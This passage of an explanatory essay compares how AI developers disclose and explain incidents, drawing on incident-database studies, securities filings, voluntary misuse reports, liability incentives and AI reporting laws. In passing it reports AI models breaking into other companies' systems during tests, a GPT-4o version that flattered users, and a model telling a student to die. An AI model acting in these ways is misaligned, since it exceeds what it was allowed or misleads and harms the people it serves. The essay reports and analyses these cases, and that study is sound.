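Even xAI's explanation was unusually full by industry standards. In March 2025, before any of the three central episodes, Richards and colleagues looked for official responses to the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Since 2023, the database's editors had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents as responses. The tag was meant for public acknowledgements that a developer or deployer made on its own initiative, but only five qualified. Most of the others were quotations that journalists or regulators had extracted, or reactions from victims, parents and legislators.

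Richards and colleagues give the total as 64 in one place, but 163 is probably right. They also write that 97% of the tagged reports failed the definition, and the five that met it are 3% of 163.

The official responses included Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay, a report on a security robot that had collided with a toddler, and Google's statement on Gemini's historical images. Richards and colleagues found that the companies said they intended to improve but did not say what they had learned. This is too harsh on Google, which soon published an explanation of how it had mistuned the image generator. The database evidently misses some good responses, though probably not enough to change the overall finding.

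Excluding cases where both the builder and the user of the tool are unknown, about 3.7% of incidents at companies that both build and run the system have a tagged response, which is close to the rate of about 4.1% for the rest. When those cases are included, these companies account for almost 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response. That gap is misleading because the tags also cover many such cases involving deepfakes, where the "responses" come from victims and lawmakers.

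*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found far more responses. The study used a language model to classify what happened after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository.

| Action after the incident | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation, by anyone | 357 | 34% |
| Removal of content, or a recall | 121 | 11% |
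| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| End of the product or feature | 47 | 4% |

The two studies disagree mainly because they count different things. Xiao and colleagues include denials, excuses and comments made under pressure from the press. They count, for example, Tesla's release of vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash. Under that definition, Meta's remark about erroneous examples and OpenAI's postmortem would each count as one statement.

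The figures further down the table are more informative, because a design change or a payment requires money or work from the company, but they are also less certain. The language model's coding matched that of human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample, and that error rate matters more for rare actions. Some repairs must also have gone unreported. Even so, companies were recorded talking about incidents more than four times as often as changing the system.

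Neither study can be used to rank the developers compared here, because Xiao and colleagues put all AI companies in one category, and Richards and colleagues identify a group of large technology companies but do not compare how each one responded.

### What companies tell investors

Securities filings allow a partial comparison by company. Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose any risk a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability if they mislead. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of the companies involved, using 24 types of risk. They checked whether each company had disclosed the relevant type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next regular filing.

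In 950 cases, half of the total, the company had not disclosed that type of risk at either point. In another 845, it had disclosed it at both. Disclosure is improving, as the share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents themselves, or 1.7%.

Disclosing a type of risk is an easy standard to meet. Gemini's message telling a student to die counts as fully covered because Alphabet's filings mentioned that general kind of risk before and after the incident, even though Google never published the cause. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

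Only Tesla differed greatly from the other companies. It had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 44% for Alphabet and 41% for Meta. When the companies hadn't disclosed the risk beforehand, Alphabet added it afterwards in 12% of cases, Microsoft in 19% and Meta in 6%. About half of Alphabet's incidents and 55% of Meta's therefore never had a matching disclosure.

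Even this small gap may not reflect openness. Tesla's incidents are mostly crashes, which are an obvious financial risk. Companies almost never disclose harms to society at large, such as disinformation, so a company with more incidents of that kind will look less open. The sample also excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and X, the developers for whom the comparison matters most, because they didn't file with the commission.

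For the private companies, the best comparison is a review that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025 of what each developer discloses voluntarily:

| Developer | Public reports on misuse | Shares threats with other developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Eight from February 2024 to October 2025 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Regular reports, plus figures on banned accounts | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | One in January 2025 | Yes |
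| Meta | Quarterly reports on its platforms, none on its most advanced AI models | Yes |
| xAI | None listed | No visible evidence |

This gives some support to the care explanation, since publishing a report doesn't depend on having many users. But xAI is also younger than the others and had less time to build a team that could write one. The last column covers only a narrow agreement on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A company could honour it fully without telling its rivals that a model flatters users or flirts with teenagers.

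The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five developers. OpenAI told the institute that it has internal procedures, with on-call staff and escalation thresholds. The other developers may have such procedures too, but outsiders can't assess them without seeing them.

### Why silence can pay

A person who sues over a defective product has to prove harm, and can demand the company's internal documents through legal discovery. McGregor warns that an honest account of a failure, written to prevent the next one, could become evidence against the company. The companies that know most about AI failures therefore have a strong reason not to write them down.

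Suppose that admitting a failure costs a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost trust, while getting caught hiding it costs $100 million. A company that counts only money would then stay silent unless the chance of discovery exceeded 10%. That chance was practically 100% for Grok's posts, so xAI had little to lose by explaining them. It was much lower for a sentence in a confidential document of more than 200 pages. This may be part of why the companies explained visible failures better than hidden decisions.

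Reporting incidents openly can also make a company's public record look worse, as misuse reports did for OpenAI and Anthropic. If customers, journalists or regulators rank companies by their incident totals, companies that report openly have another reason to stop publishing.

Developers also have some incentives to disclose their failures. Willison (2025) praised OpenAI's postmortem, and a company's explanation tends to replace speculation by others. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that disclosure can reduce harm. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings, and AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published the results. In both cases, though, the companies could not choose whether the figures became public.

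McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. This could make products safer, but the public would learn nothing, and comparing developers would be no easier. He also argues for a blameless culture like aviation's, where people report mistakes because they know the purpose is to prevent the next one.

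That model suits a failure like xAI's code update, in which someone apparently restored old instructions by accident. It suits Meta's rule much less well, because managers overruled staff who had reported the danger. An engineer who makes a mistake may need protection from blame to speak about it, but protecting the executive who ignored the warning would remove one of the few consequences of ignoring it.

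### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting laws could change these incentives by making silence illegal. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the main ones as of May 2026:

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Must the public see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | No |
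| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities | No |

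Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI. They seem to have overlooked China, where rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content and to report both the content and misuse by users to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute describes these rules as policing information rather than catastrophic risks.

A voluntary EU code of practice sets more detailed requirements for general-purpose model developers who sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute, they must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and include a timeline, the harm caused and a root cause analysis. They must then update the authorities every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

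All three companies could have met the first deadline for their central episodes, at least with a preliminary report. The updates would have been more demanding. OpenAI kept the restored version of GPT-4o as the default until August, so if it had been required to report every four weeks, it would have had to explain to a regulator several times why it was keeping a model that flattered users.

Such a duty probably would not have applied. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. The American laws are narrower still. Grok's posts, Meta's rule and the GPT-4o update involved no catastrophe, security breach or loss of control, so xAI, Meta and OpenAI would probably not have had to report them in California or New York. The incidents of 2026 in which models broke into other companies' systems during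 tests come much closer to what those laws cover.

One argument for confidential reporting is that a company may tell a regulator things it would never disclose to a plaintiff's lawyer or a competitor. But parents can't use confidential reports to choose a chatbot, and researchers can't use them to compare developers. EU authorities also have no mandate to combine the reports they receive under the two articles.

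In June 2026 members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that would define terms such as vulnerability, misuse and safety incident and prepare for federal reporting. McGregor hopes governments will begin with security incidents, because agencies have long experience collecting them and companies object less. That is probably the easiest way to start, but a system limited to security incidents would have missed all three central episodes.
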